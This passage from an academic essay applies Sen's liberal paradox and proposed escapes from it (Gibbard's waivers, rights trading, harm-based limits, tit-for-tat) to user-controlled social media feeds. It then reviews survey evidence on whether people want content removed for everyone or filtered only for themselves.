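The philosopher Robert Nozick denied that rights have anything to do with ranking social states. In a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that Mezzetti quotes, Nozick says that each person may exercise their rights as they choose, which fixes some features of the world. If any choice remains after that, society can make it using a social ranking. "Rights do not determine a social ordering", he writes, but set the limits within which society chooses.

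In the sermon example, Ann filters out the clip, which eliminates (1,0) and (1,1), and Ben lets it in, which eliminates (0,0). Only (0,1) is left, so society has nothing to rank. It never compares (0,1) with (1,0), because (1,0) is no longer available. A real platform would still face some common questions, such as which posts to remove for everyone, and a vote or a social ranking could settle those.

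This is an attractive account of what people usually mean by a right. When Ann sets a filter, she decides what will be on her screen rather than offering an opinion about how society should rank two complete descriptions of the world. But the account requires that people can exercise their rights at the same time without interfering with each other, and Nozick simply asserts that they can. As the case of muting showed, this is true of feeds only after somebody has decided which settings belong to whom.

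Economists later made Nozick's idea precise with a game form, which lists the actions each person may take and the outcome of each combination. McQuillin and Sugden (2009), in *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights*, explain that this description does not include people's preferences. A "legitimate" action is one that the rules allow, whether or not the rules are morally good. Ann's right is then her freedom to switch the filter on or off. By switching it on, she can ensure that the outcome is either (0,0) or (0,1), but Ben's choice determines which.

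Sen's condition differs because what it requires depends on what Ann prefers. Sugden (1985), in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, argues that this is a misleading way to characterize liberty, and that Sen's later defence of it fails. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, in *Individual Rights Revisited*, likewise argue that Sen's concept often conflicts with our intuitive view of rights and leaves out important kinds of rights. An example in Pattanaik and Xu (2006), *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, may illustrate their point. The right not to be arrested without a warrant restricts what the police may do, and we can state it in full without knowing what anyone wants.

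### Ann and Ben play a game

Game forms describe rights well, but they don't remove the unwelcome result. Even if nobody ranks the social states, the service still produces one of them, and we can ask whether everyone would have preferred another.

Sen later stated his condition in terms of choice instead of ranking. As Pattanaik and Xu explain it, a person has a right only if there are two outcomes such that, when the person prefers one, society must not choose the other from any set that contains both. In the sermon example, Ann's rights rule out (1,0) and (1,1), because in each case she would rather have the same state without the clip in her feed. Ben's rights rule out (0,0) and, again, (1,0). The Pareto principle rules out (0,1), since both prefer (1,0). No outcome is left, so any procedure must violate at least one of the requirements. User sovereignty violates the Pareto principle.

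If we add Ann's and Ben's preferences to the game form, we get an ordinary game. Here 4 stands for a person's best outcome and 1 for their worst:

| | Ben filters the clip out | Ben lets the clip in |
|---|---|---|
| Ann filters the clip out | (0,0): Ann 4, Ben 1 | (0,1): Ann 2, Ben 2 |
| Ann lets the clip in | (1,0): Ann 3, Ben 3 | (1,1): Ann 1, Ben 4 |

Ann gets one more point by filtering the clip out, and Ben gets one more by letting it in, regardless of what the other does. They end up with 2 points each when they could have had 3 each, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

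It is also another way to describe the earlier result about honest choice. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player has an action that is best for them whatever the other does. Under voting by committees with separable preferences, that action is to choose honestly. Ann needn't think about Ben when she sets her filter, which makes user sovereignty easy to use but also leads them both to the worse result.

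Those who see rights as game forms generally accept this. Suzumura and Yoshihara (2008) note in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights* that these accounts don't claim to resolve Sen's problem, and that several natural versions of it reappear. Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997) work out in *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes* which properties of a game form lead to a conflict with the Pareto criterion, under different assumptions about how people play.

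The comparison with prisoners is limited because, in the usual story, each prisoner wants a shorter sentence for himself, which is his own business. But Ann loses a point mainly because Ben hears a preacher she dislikes, so anyone who discounts nosy preferences can accept the whole table and still deny that anything has gone wrong. The exam example is harder to dismiss this way, since the students lose something that clearly concerns them.

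### When rights conflict without the Pareto principle

Gibbard, who also came up with the story of Alice and Bob, found a case in which rights conflict with each other and the Pareto principle plays no part. In terms of feeds, suppose that the clip is now an ordinary music video. Ann wants to have the same feed as Ben, perhaps because she admires his taste. Ben wants a different feed from Ann's, because he likes to think of himself as original. Each controls only their own feed. Then:

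1. Ann prefers (0,0) to (1,0), since the feeds match.
2. Ben prefers (1,0) to (1,1), since they differ.
3. Ann prefers (1,1) to (0,1), since they match.
4. Ben prefers (0,1) to (0,0), since they differ.

Only the named person's feed changes in each comparison, so each comparison falls within that person's control. If society follows all four judgements, its ranking is circular, and any state it chooses violates somebody's right in Sen's sense.

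This case requires stronger rights than Sen's theorem does, since Ann and Ben each control two pairs of states instead of one. But user sovereignty gives people control over their own feeds whatever other people's feeds contain, and Pattanaik and Xu think extending the condition to all such pairs fits Sen's idea. The preferences are also not separable, because what Ann wants in her feed depends on what Ben has in his. The guarantee that people do best by choosing honestly therefore no longer applies.

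If Ann and Ben can see each other's feeds and change their settings as often as they like, they may never stop. From (0,0), Ben adds the video, Ann adds it too, Ben removes it, and Ann removes it, which brings them back to where they started. There is no Nash equilibrium in which each person picks a fixed setting, because in every state one of them has a reason to change. If each may choose only once, one of them will wish they had chosen differently, whichever of the four states they end up in.

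This case supports the view of rights as permitted actions. Suppose Ann leaves the video out and Ben, without her knowledge, lets it in. She would have preferred to have it too, so according to Sen's condition society has failed to respect her right. Yet nobody stopped her from choosing anything. She controlled what was in her feed but not whether it matched Ben's, and it is hard to see why she should have controlled that. Pattanaik and Xu make the general point, in discussing freedom, that a person may be able to choose among actions without being able to choose an outcome, because the outcome also depends on what others do.

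The argument doesn't help with the sermon, though. Ann and Ben's preferences in that case were separable, so each got what they wanted in their own feed given what the other did. Treating rights as permitted actions therefore leads to the same state as Sen's rights, (0,1), and both people still prefer (1,0). Pressler's *Rights and Social Choice* argues that apparent conflicts between rights and the Pareto principle come from either excessive demands on the social choice rule or an unacceptable idea of what a right is. The second diagnosis fits the music video well but the sermon less well, because in the sermon case we can describe Ann's and Ben's rights as just the use of a filter and still get the disputed result.

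### What is at stake in the word "rule"

Part of the disagreement is only about what "aggregation rule" means. User sovereignty is an aggregation rule if the term covers any procedure that turns many people's choices into one social state, since it turns all users' settings into a complete set of feeds, but not if the rule has to rank the states or identify which is better for society. Nozick is right that it doesn't need to do that. Both sides would fill in the table of Ann's and Ben's actions in the same way. Pattanaik and Xu themselves warn against separating actions from outcomes too sharply, because some rights described in terms of actions can easily be redescribed in terms of outcomes.

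Both approaches require a collective decision about who controls what. Gaertner and his co-authors asked how society decides which actions a person may take. Sen replied in 1992 that the relationship between the two approaches depends on this question. "We must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'", he wrote, adding that we have to examine what they contain and why.

Suzumura and Yoshihara illustrate the problem with a smoker and a non-smoker in the same train compartment. The railway can let the smoker smoke freely, in which case the non-smoker may leave, or it can require the non-smoker's permission. With the preferences they assume, the first rule leads to a smoker alone in the compartment and the second to two people sitting in clean air. Both rules are game forms, and each gives somebody a right, so the railway needs some other basis for choosing between them. Suzumura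 and Yoshihara therefore add an earlier stage, in which society chooses among game forms by combining people's judgements about procedures as well as outcomes. They find conditions under which society can do this democratically and arrive at a liberal system of rights.

A service that lets all users control their own feeds has made the same kind of choice as the railway. That choice is easy for cycling posts but harder for mutes, replies and posts about other people.

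Ann and Ben both prefer (1,0), and the remaining dispute is whether this gives anyone a reason to change what the service does, which has little to do with the word "rule". Nozick would leave the result alone, because each of them has done only what they had a right to do. Someone who gives weight to the Pareto principle will look for a way to reach (1,0), perhaps by letting Ann and Ben trade away control of their filters, as Gibbard proposed.

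## Proposed ways out of the theorem and what they would mean for feeds

Trading filters is one of several ways economists and philosophers have tried to escape Sen's theorem. The sermon example is a good test for all of them. From best to worst, Ann ranks the four states (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1), and Ben ranks them (1,1), (1,0), (0,1), (0,0). User sovereignty leads to (0,1), although both prefer (1,0). A proposal has to either show why (0,1) is acceptable or get them to (1,0) without giving up too much.

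### Leaving some preferences out of the count

Sen's own proposal, from 1976, keeps the rights and restricts the Pareto principle. It relies on the difference between preferring one state to another and wanting that preference to count in a collective decision. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, reconstructs and extends the idea. He uses "liberal" as a technical term for someone who wants their preferences to count only where they fit with what other people want in those people's own personal spheres. A liberal may keep all their tastes and never has to give up a preference about their own affairs.

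For Ann and Ben, the procedure works like this:

1. List the judgements that somebody's right protects. Ann's rights put (0,0) above (1,0) and (0,1) above (1,1). Ben's put (0,1) above (0,0) and (1,1) above (1,0).
2. Find a complete ranking that contains all four. There are three, and each has (0,1) at the top and (1,0) at the bottom. They differ only in how they order the two states in between.
3. Keep only those of the liberal's preferences that agree with this ranking. If Ann is the liberal and uses the ranking (0,1), (1,1), (0,0), (1,0), two of her six comparisons survive, and both are about her own feed.
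4. Apply the Pareto principle to what remains. Ann no longer puts forward her preference for (1,0) over (0,1), so the two are not unanimous, and society can choose (0,1).

Suzumura analyses this pattern of preferences in Gibbard's case about the colour of two people's bedroom walls. He proves that a single liberal is enough to reconcile rights with the restricted Pareto principle, whatever people's preferences are, because any one person can break a unanimous agreement. The result protects only unconditional preferences, such as Ann's wish to avoid the sermon whatever Ben sees. It doesn't protect the wishes of the pair in the music video example, one of whom wanted to match and the other to differ.

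A service that adopted this idea would keep user sovereignty but ignore opinions about other people's feeds, for instance in the surveys it uses to choose default settings. Ann could filter the preacher out of her own feed, but the service wouldn't act on her complaint that Ben still sees him.

The procedure doesn't always give a definite result. In the proof of Sen's theorem for pairs with no state in common, Ruth had the final say over x and y, and Tom over z and w. Suzumura counts thirteen complete rankings that respect both rights. Depending on who is the liberal and which ranking they use, society may choose x, choose z, or treat the two as equally good. He suggests that a "well-informed umpire" could pick the ranking for people who want to be liberal but don't know everybody's wishes. On a platform, the company would presumably pick it.

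The example of the leaked exam answers, where every student would be better off if nobody saw them than if everybody did, raises a more serious difficulty. Each student's right puts "I see them" above "I don't". If we start with nobody seeing the answers and add one student at a time, each step is an improvement according to that student's right. A liberal student must therefore drop the preference for "nobody" over "everybody", although it concerns only the student's own grade. Sen's proposal lets students refuse to be liberals on this question, but a single liberal is enough to break the unanimity. So the formal device can't separate nosy preferences from complaints about material externalities, and somebody still has to consider what the preferences are about.

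Suzumura and Suga (1986), in *Gibbardian libertarian claims revisited*, find that one "socially unconcerned" person would resolve the paradox as well as one liberal would. A large platform surely has such a user, but adding a stranger who doesn't care about sermons breaks the unanimity without changing anything between Ann and Ben.

In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang proposes excluding the satisfaction of racist or malicious preferences from social welfare, and supports this with a comparison of Sen's. In one case, a government takes money from a rich person and gives it to a poor one. In the other, it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. Suppose both people are as satisfied in the second case as in the first. If only satisfaction matters, the two cases are equally good, which is hard to believe. The philosopher R. M. Hare had replied to such examples that,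 in real life, hateful desires are never strong enough to outweigh the suffering of their victims. Chang answers that even weak desires can outweigh that suffering if enough people have them. This matters for feeds because if a million users are each slightly annoyed that a small sect can watch its own sermons, their annoyance adds up to a large total.

Yet Chang keeps the Pareto principle and gives it priority over fairness. He applies fairness only when people's preferences conflict and somebody wants to invoke it. If Ann complains about Ben's sermons and Ben wants to keep them, her distaste does not count. If both prefer (1,0), neither objects. This solution requires that people can give up their rights.

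### Giving way when insisting would backfire

Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people should waive a right when using it would do them no good. Suppose Ann has a right to x over y. Under Gibbard's rule, as Suzumura formalizes it, she waives the right if others could respond to x in a way that leaves her with something she likes no better than y. They may respond by using their own rights or by making a change that everyone wants. A response that brings her back to y itself doesn't count.

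At (1,0), Ann would like to switch her filter on and get (0,0). But Ben would then let the clip into his own feed, leading to (0,1), which she likes less than (1,0). So she waives her right. Ben would like to move from (1,0) to (1,1), but Ann would respond by switching her filter on, which again leads to (0,1), so he waives his right too. They keep their other two rights, which rule out (1,1) and (0,0). The Pareto principle rules out (0,1), leaving (1,0).

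Under the corresponding feed policy, a service would predict how other people will react to a user's filter and relax the filter when it would backfire. Ann would open the app and find the sermon she had asked not to see. In the bedroom walls example, Suzumura calls the same result "rather hard to swallow", because both people get the colour they unconditionally dislike.

Gibbard's defenders can answer that Ann prefers this result to the one her filter would have produced. That is true only if Ben also gives way. If Ann drops her filter and Ben changes nothing, they end up at (1,1), her worst state. A formula applied to both at once can prevent this, but neither can prevent it alone, so a waiver is in Ann's interest only as part of a bargain with Ben.

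Results under Gibbard's rule also depend on how it treats ties. The economist Jerry Kelly argued that people should waive a right only if using it would leave them strictly worse off, not if it would leave them equally well off. Suzumura proves that no collective rule can satisfy this seemingly reasonable revision for all preferences. Suppose Ann wants her feed to match Ben's, likes (0,0) best and (1,1) next, and doesn't care which way the feeds differ if they must. Ben wants them to differ, likes (1,0) best and (0,1) next, and doesn't care which way they match. Whoever uses a right can expect the other to respond, which leaves the first person no better or worse off than at the start. If the service follows Gibbard's version, Ann and Ben therefore waive all four of their rights. If it follows Kelly's, they keep all four, and together these rule out every state.

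### Letting people trade

If each waiver is half of a bargain, we could let people bargain openly. Ann agrees to watch the sermon if Ben agrees to miss it, and each gets 3 points instead of 2. A service could support this with conditional filters that take effect only when both people have signed up, such as "let this clip into my feed as long as Ben keeps it out of his".

The economist James Buchanan is often associated with this approach. *Buchanan as Classical Liberal* treats rights as separate sets of permitted actions, as game forms do. On this view, Ann and Ben's bad result gives them an opportunity to make a deal and is not an objection to their rights.

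Alon Harel and Shmuel Nitzan proposed that people exchange their rights. Ann would control Ben's feed and Ben would control Ann's. Both have a reason to agree, since each cares more about the other's feed than their own. After the exchange, Ann keeps the clip out of Ben's feed and Ben puts it into hers, whatever the other does. The outcome is (1,0), and society's ranking contains no cycle.

Suzumura objects that letting one person decide, by their own preferences, what another may read is paternalism, not liberalism. He also finds a technical fault in Harel and Nitzan's scheme, which lets people exchange single states between the pairs they control. In an example with five states, this turns a consistent assignment of rights into one where the rights conflict even without the Pareto principle. The paternalism objection has less force against an exchange that both people chose, at least if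 they can cancel it. But an exchange that either can cancel at any moment is of little use, because of the incentives Sen pointed out.

Sen doubted that such contracts would hold. Once Ben has kept the clip out of his feed, Ann can raise her score from 3 to 4 by breaking her promise, and Ben is tempted to do the same. Somebody would have to check that Ann is watching and that Ben isn't, and Sen thought that such policing of private life would itself threaten liberty. A reader commenting on Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) made a similar point about the original story, saying that an agreement between friends about who reads the book makes sense, but that a formal contract enforced by the state would be dystopian.

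A platform could enforce a deal with gentler tools than a state's, such as locking both filters or requiring deposits. Saari and Petron describe how an enforcement fee, a penalty for the cheat and compensation for the victim can change a Prisoner's Dilemma into a game in which people do best by keeping their word. Suppose, for Ann and Ben, that points measure real amounts, the fee is half a point each when both keep the deal, and a cheat loses 2 points to the victim. If Ben keeps the deal, Ann gets 2.5 by keeping it and 2 by cheating. If Ben cheats, she gets 3 by keeping it and 2 by cheating too. She should therefore keep the deal either way, and so should Ben. But the service can enforce only the settings. Ann could still play the sermon muted while she cooks, and Ben could still watch it on a friend's phone.

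Sen also doubted whether a liberal would sign at all. Ben may prefer (1,0) and still think that what Ann watches is none of his business. If so, he doesn't want that preference to count and won't offer her a deal based on it. Supporters of free contract can reply that this gives Ben a reason not to sign, but no reason to forbid a deal between people who feel differently. *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023), a history of the debates from 1970 to 1996, finds that Sen's critics, including Buchanan, concluded through different arguments that Sen's own liberalism is "illiberal".

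I think the reply succeeds against a ban on such deals, but a service that built them into its software would have to worry about people being pressured into them. If Ben is Ann's landlord, her agreement to watch his favourite preacher may be weak evidence of what she wants. Kaushik Basu, who had earlier written "The Right to Give Up Rights", observes in *Coercion contract and the limits of the market* (2007) that the principle of free contract depends on an account of what counts as voluntary, which economists have seldom discussed. He looks for general rules about when to override contracts while still accepting the Pareto principle.

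People could also make the bargain earlier, before they know which clips they will quarrel about. In *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996), Dennis Mueller considers rights that all members of a community agree on in a constitution. A similar paradox can still arise, but if the community chose well which actions to protect, it should be rare and do little harm. A feed service could similarly have a general rule about filters that users accept when they join. Ann and Ben would still get (0,1), but cases like theirs should seldom come up.

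### Limiting rights by harm

Saari and Petron would take away a person's final say where using it imposes a strong negative externality, their term for a choice that somebody else opposes by more than one place in their own ranking. According to their Theorem 2, the choices people may still make never produce a cycle when combined with the Pareto principle. In Theorem 3, they claim that everyone suffers a strong negative externality in every cycle, which is true of Ann and Ben but not of every third user. The theorem also states that the choices on at least two pairs in each cycle impose such an externality on someone.

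Both theorems concern places in a ranking, so we can count the states in between for each of Ann's and Ben's rights:

| Choice | Who makes it | States between the two in the chooser's ranking | States between the two in the other's opposite ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) over (1,0) | Ann | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) over (1,1) | Ann | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) over (0,0) | Ben | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) over (1,0) | Ben | 0 | 1 |

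The rule therefore suspends all four rights. Only the judgement that (1,0) is better than (0,1) remains, and one judgement can't form a cycle. But both people lose control over their own feeds, and the rule excludes only (0,1), without determining which of the other outcomes the service should choose.

The rule can also suspend rights when there is no cycle to prevent. The milder version of Ben ranks the states (1,1), (0,1), (1,0), (0,0), and his preferences produce no cycle with Ann's. He opposes Ann's choices by only one place, so she keeps her rights. But Ann's ranking hasn't changed, and she still opposes his choices by more than one place. Ben therefore loses control of his feed, and Ann gets a veto over it because she dislikes his preacher.

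With more users, vetoes become easier to get. Suppose Tom would rather that neither Ruth nor Ines saw a clip, whatever the other sees. With everything else fixed, their two feeds can be in four states. Four pairs of these states differ in only one feed, and Tom has an objection in each pair. But any ranking of four states has only three pairs of neighbours, so in at least one of Tom's four pairs, another state must rank between the two. His objection in that pair counts as strong, even if he hardly cares. People would also have a reason to exaggerate. The milder Ben could suspend Ann's rights too by reporting the original Ben's ranking.

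Saari and Petron offer the partial answer that complaining takes effort in practice. Many places limit how loudly people may play music in public, but the authorities act only if someone complains, and the effort required keeps out trivial objections. They also mention refinements, such as counting how many people a choice affects or measuring how strongly they feel, and both would help. But pressing a "report" button takes much less effort than calling the police, so a feed service would need some other way to discourage trivial complaints.

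Following the philosopher John Rawls, Suzumura decides whether a right holds by comparing how well off the worst-off person is in each state. Ann can't insist on x over y if the worst-off person in y is at least as well off as the worst-off person in x. Suppose we can compare Ann's points with Ben's. In the sermon case, the worst-off person has 3 points at (1,0) but only 1 at (0,0) and at (1,1). Ann therefore loses her right to move from (1,0) to (0,0), and Ben loses his to move from (1,0) to (1,1). They keep their other rights, and with the Pareto principle the result is (1,0).

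Unlike Saari and Petron's count, this test can distinguish the sermon from the video that reveals where Ann lives. If Ben's knowing her address would harm Ann more than missing the video could harm him, he loses the right to let it into his feed, whatever is in hers. But the test requires somebody to compare Ann's fear with Ben's curiosity, which can't be done from a list of rankings.

John Stuart Mill's version of the harm principle is based on effects on people's interests, so it doesn't require comparing how strongly they feel. In *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, Green (2019) interprets it as letting a group make a change its members want as long as the change doesn't damage the interests of anyone outside the group. Disapproval alone doesn't count as damage, even if every outsider disapproves. Ben may therefore watch the sermon, but a rule against publishing home addresses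 would be justified. Many complaints about feeds could be sorted this way.

But Mill's principle doesn't settle the choice between (0,1) and (1,0). If the sermon damages nobody's interests, Ann may move from (1,0) to (0,0) by herself, Ben may then move to (0,1) by himself, and the two together may move back to (1,0). The permitted changes form a cycle. This isn't a contradiction, because permitting a change is different from judging it an improvement. The principle determines who may act, but it doesn't answer Sen's question about rankings.

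Green also finds conditions under which Mill's principle and the Pareto criterion allow exactly the same changes. One is that people are "nonpaternalistic", roughly that they go along with any change that leaves their own interests intact and that everyone else wants. Ann opposes Ben's viewing even though it leaves her own interests intact, so the two criteria can allow different changes in her case. People who accept Mill's principle may also disagree about what their interests are. If Ann thinks the preacher is turning their town against people like her, she will call Ben's viewing a harm. Whether she is right is a question of fact, and we can't settle it by looking at her ranking.

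### Relying on reciprocity

Ann and Ben might manage without a contract if they face the same situation often enough. Suppose the preacher releases a new sermon every week. Under a strategy called tit-for-tat, Ann watches the first sermon, and afterwards watches only if Ben skipped the previous one. Ben skips the first sermon, and afterwards skips only if Ann watched the previous one. Saari and Petron conclude in their Theorem 4 that people can always use such a strategy when a problem involving decisive people repeats forever. They derive this from their Theorem 3, arguing that anyone who imposes a strong negative externality can have one imposed on them in return.

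Whether the threat works depends on how much people care about the future. Suppose again that points measure real amounts, and that a point next week is worth d points today, with d between 0 and 1. If Ann skips one sermon and then goes back to watching, she gets 4 points this week and 1 next week, when Ben retaliates, instead of 3 and 3. Cheating doesn't pay if

4 + d ≤ 3 + 3d,

that is, if d is at least one half. Two neighbours who expect to argue about the preacher for years should be able to keep this up.

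Suzumura gets a related result without repeating the game. If people choose plans for responding to each other and can predict each other's plans, both (0,1) and (1,0) can be stable in Ann and Ben's game. Of these, only (1,0) is Pareto efficient. In the music video example, no outcome is stable under these assumptions.

Tit-for-tat is less likely to work between strangers on a large platform. If Ann meets Ben again with probability p, next week's point is worth only p × d to her, which is close to zero when the next person could be any of a million others. She also can't retaliate unless she knows what Ben did, and filters are normally private. Saari and Petron concede that tit-for-tat assumes continual interaction, and that when there are several decisive people, several may have to coordinate the punishment. They also give the example of smokers in restaurants, who once had little to fear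 from non-smokers because non-smokers had no power to impose sanctions. People who use anonymous accounts and private filters have much the same immunity from retaliation.

If the students agree to filter out leaked answers every week and all stop filtering as soon as one cheats, three students will keep the agreement when d is at least one quarter. With more students, a smaller d is enough because the punishment is worse. But a larger group is also more likely to trigger the punishment by accident. If each of a thousand students slips up in 1% of weeks, the chance of a week without a lapse is about 1 in 23,000, so the punishment would begin almost at once.

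Reciprocity therefore suits small groups in which people know each other and can see each other's settings. A service could encourage it by hosting such groups, but if filters were visible, Ben would see that Ann had muted him. Regular contact might also help by changing what people want. If Ann stopped minding what Ben watches, they would not need a strategy. Sen suggested early on that liberty may depend less on rules for social choice than on people coming to respect each other's personal choices. Sen (1996) returns in *Rights* to how people form preferences when their lives are interdependent.

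### What a feed service would have to know

Under user sovereignty, a service's settings show that Ann has filtered out the sermon and Ben has let it in. The settings would be the same if Ben's preferences were milder, or if neither cared about the other's feed. Ann and Ben both prefer another state only in the original case. Clicks and likes don't reveal the difference either, because they record what people do with their own feeds. So the service can't tell from its ordinary records whether Ann and Ben would both prefer another state.

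Gibbard's waivers require the most information that the service doesn't have. To know when Ann's filter would backfire, the service has to know how she and Ben rank whole combinations of feeds and predict how each would respond. Saari and Petron's rule doesn't require predictions, but it requires the same rankings. A service could ask people for their rankings, but even a small network has far too many combinations for anyone to rank, and under either rule some people could gain by lying. Suzumura's test based on the worst-off person requires comparisons of how well off different people are as well.

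Trading burdens the service less, because Ann and Ben know their own preferences and can work out a deal themselves. The service needs to know only the terms and whether Ann and Ben have kept to them. It can check their settings, but not whether Ann is paying attention. Tit-for-tat requires users to know each other's past choices, which the service has on record but usually keeps private for good reason.

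Applying Mill's principle requires facts about damage to interests. A platform can recognize a home address in a video, but it would have to measure how much one person's choice of feed changes what others see or believe. Sen's restriction of the Pareto principle requires the least information in a case like Ann and Ben's, since honouring what each wants in their own feed is enough to reach (0,1). The service doesn't have to know anything about their nosy preferences, provided it is right to treat them as merely nosy.

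## Surveys on whether people care what appears in other people's feeds

The dispute between Ann and Ben arises only if each cares enough about what appears in the other's feed to accept a worse feed of their own to change it. There is a fair amount of survey evidence on whether people care, but almost none on how much they would give up.

### Removing posts for everyone or filtering them for oneself

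Jhaver and Zhang (2023), in *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 984 American adults in November 2022 about hate speech, violent content and sexually explicit content. Respondents rated their support for platforms taking down such posts "so that no users can see them". They also rated their support for a setting, shown in a picture, that lets each user decide how much of this content to filter out. In a separate question, they had to choose between the two.

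| | Hate speech | Violent content | Sexually explicit content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support removal for everyone | 72.8% | 73.1% | 66.2% |
| Support offering personal settings | 69.9% | 72.6% | 72.1% |
| Choose personal settings over removal for everyone | 52.4% | 52.0% | 55.3% |

For hate speech, support for the two approaches adds up to 142.7%, so at least 42.7% of respondents supported both. When respondents had to choose one, they split almost evenly. The margin of error for a sample this size is about 3 percentage points, so only the result for sexually explicit content is clearly different from a tie. *Take the Power Back* (2026), a paper about tools against hate speech on Instagram, cites the survey as showing that users prefer personal moderation, which overstates the preference. The personal setting could also be turned down to "no moderation", so people who wanted no filtering had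 a reason to choose it.

Close to half the respondents therefore wanted removal for everyone, even though the alternative would have let them filter their own feeds. This is good evidence that many people care what others see, but some respondents may not have wanted to bother with a setting or may have doubted that it would work.

Larger international surveys find more support for removal, but they didn't offer a personal filter as an alternative. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) asked 13,475 people in ten countries to imagine a post that called its targets "filthy animals" and demanded their punishment. Respondents could have the platform leave the post alone, add a warning label, reduce its reach, remove it or suspend the account. Removal or suspension was chosen by 72.4%, and the share ranged from 56.1%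 in the United States to 82.1% in France. Another 6.9% chose to leave the post alone. No option matched the preference of a respondent who wanted the post out of their own feed but didn't mind others seeing it.

The University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* reports more results from what appears to be the same survey, carried out in autumn 2024. Of all respondents, 79% thought that platforms should remove incitements to violence, while 14% thought that threats should stay online so that users could respond. About a third (35%) said platforms should be mainly responsible for making social media safe, while 31% chose individual citizens and 30% chose governments. Those who chose citizens may have had personal filters in mind, or they may equally have meant that people should behave better.

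The Reuters Institute's *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content* reports on a 2024 study in eight countries with an even narrower question. Respondents could say that platforms or the national government should have greater responsibility for content policies, or that they didn't know. Between 51% and 70% chose platforms for social media, video sites, messaging apps and search engines. People who would rather decide for themselves could also prefer companies to politicians.

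### The third-person effect

The third-person effect is a common explanation for why people want to restrict what others see. In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison argued that people think the media influence others more than themselves. He described censorship as one of the most interesting consequences of this belief, and later studies linked it to support for censorship.

Jhaver and Zhang asked respondents to rate statements such as "Seeing hate speech posts on social media has a powerful influence on my attitudes" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Respondents also rated a statement about their behaviour, and then the same two statements about other people. For hate speech, the average rating was 3.89 for the statements about themselves and 5.28 for those about other people. The gaps for violent and sexually explicit content were about as large.

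In a representative sample, the "other people" are roughly the respondents themselves, so the average effect they report on themselves and the average they report on others can hardly both be right. Jhaver and Zhang conclude that the public overestimates the effect on others. But people may just as well underestimate the effect on themselves, and the survey can't show which because it didn't measure actual effects.

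People who perceived more influence on others were more likely to support both removal and personal settings, but the link with removal was about twice as strong. When people had to choose between the two, each additional point of perceived influence multiplied the odds of choosing personal settings by 0.735 for hate speech, 0.752 for violent content and 0.857 for sexually explicit content. For hate speech, one additional point would lower a 50% chance of choosing personal settings to 42%. Strong support for free speech raised the odds of choosing personal settings, by a factor of 2.7 for hate speech.

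These are correlations from a single survey, and the causation may be reversed, since people who already want a ban have a reason to say that the posts are powerful. The statements also use the phrase "powerful influence", which could describe a harmful or a harmless influence.

### Three motives behind the same answer

Suppose Tom wants a platform to remove a post that insults immigrants, although he could easily filter it out of his own feed. He may find it disgusting that anyone enjoys such posts. He may worry about Ruth, who reads them and is becoming bitter and anxious. Or he may fear that reading them will lead Ruth to attack Ines, an immigrant who lives next door. He would give the same survey answer in all three cases.

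We can separate Tom's motives by asking what would change his mind. If he learned that the posts have no effect on their readers, he would still find them distasteful but would no longer have reason for concern or fear. If he learned that they make Ruth miserable but don't change how she treats anyone, he would stop fearing for Ines but still be concerned about Ruth.

Distaste and concern are both nosy preferences, though concern is kinder. Fear of what Ruth will do is different, because Tom wants to prevent an assault and would not object to her reading if it were harmless. The assault would hurt Ines even if nobody had any opinion about Ruth's feed, so Tom is reporting a material externality he expects. His fear may be mistaken, and evidence about how readers behave could show that, but such evidence could not show his distaste to be mistaken.

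The difference between Tom's distaste and his warning also affects how we apply Sen's theorem. If Tom is right, two social states that seem to differ only in Ruth's feed also differ in whether Ines is safe, and it is doubtful that the choice between them belongs to Ruth's personal sphere. A service that discounts nosy preferences, as Sen's own solution would allow, should still consider Tom's warning even if it ignores his distaste.

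The surveys do little to separate these motives. Jhaver and Zhang asked separate questions about attitudes and behaviour but averaged the answers. It would have been hard to learn much from the difference anyway. For hate speech's influence on others, the two answers had a reliability score of 0.92, which for two questions corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. Neither question mentioned harm to a third person, and Jhaver and Zhang acknowledge that their design didn't let them explore motives in depth.

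Kozyreva and colleagues (2023) come closer to this question in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*. They ran a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a case to see which ones change people's decisions. The 2,564 respondents in the United States saw posts that denied the Holocaust, climate change or an election result, or opposed vaccination, along with information about the account and the consequences of the misinformation. Respondents then decided whether to remove the post and whether to penalize the account. A majority put stopping harmful misinformation ahead of protecting free speech.

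Respondents were more willing to remove posts when the consequences were severe, which suggests that they weren't acting on distaste alone. They were also more willing when the account had offended before. But the number of followers made little or no difference, even though a post from a popular account can reach far more people and so do more harm. Respondents may have been judging partly how much the poster deserved to be punished.

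In all ten countries that Theocharis and colleagues surveyed, people who put protection from harm ahead of free speech were more likely to want the post removed or the account suspended. The gap between people near the two ends of that scale ranged from 11 percentage points in Slovakia to 30 in Sweden and the United States. The scale didn't specify who was to be protected. Since the post called for a group to be punished, respondents had an obvious reason to fear for that group's members, and their answers may be weak evidence of how people feel about sermons or cycling videos.

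### What people would give up

Even if all of this support for removal came from nosy preferences, it wouldn't show that Sen's conflict arises. The sermon dispute disappeared when Ben became milder. It would also disappear if Ann still disliked the preacher but would rather let Ben watch him than watch in Ben's place. In a survey, this milder Ann and the original Ann would both vote to remove the clip for everyone.

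Jhaver and Zhang think their results suggest that the public wants platforms to protect vulnerable people even if that means less personal control. They may be right, but a person who would have set the filter to its maximum gives up almost no control by choosing removal for everyone.

Almost no survey asks whether people would accept a worse feed of their own to change somebody else's. Researchers could first find a kind of post that a respondent doesn't want to see, and then offer two options:

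- Five of these posts appear in your feed every day, and none appear in the feed of another user who wants to see them.
- None appear in your feed, and five appear in the other user's feed every day.
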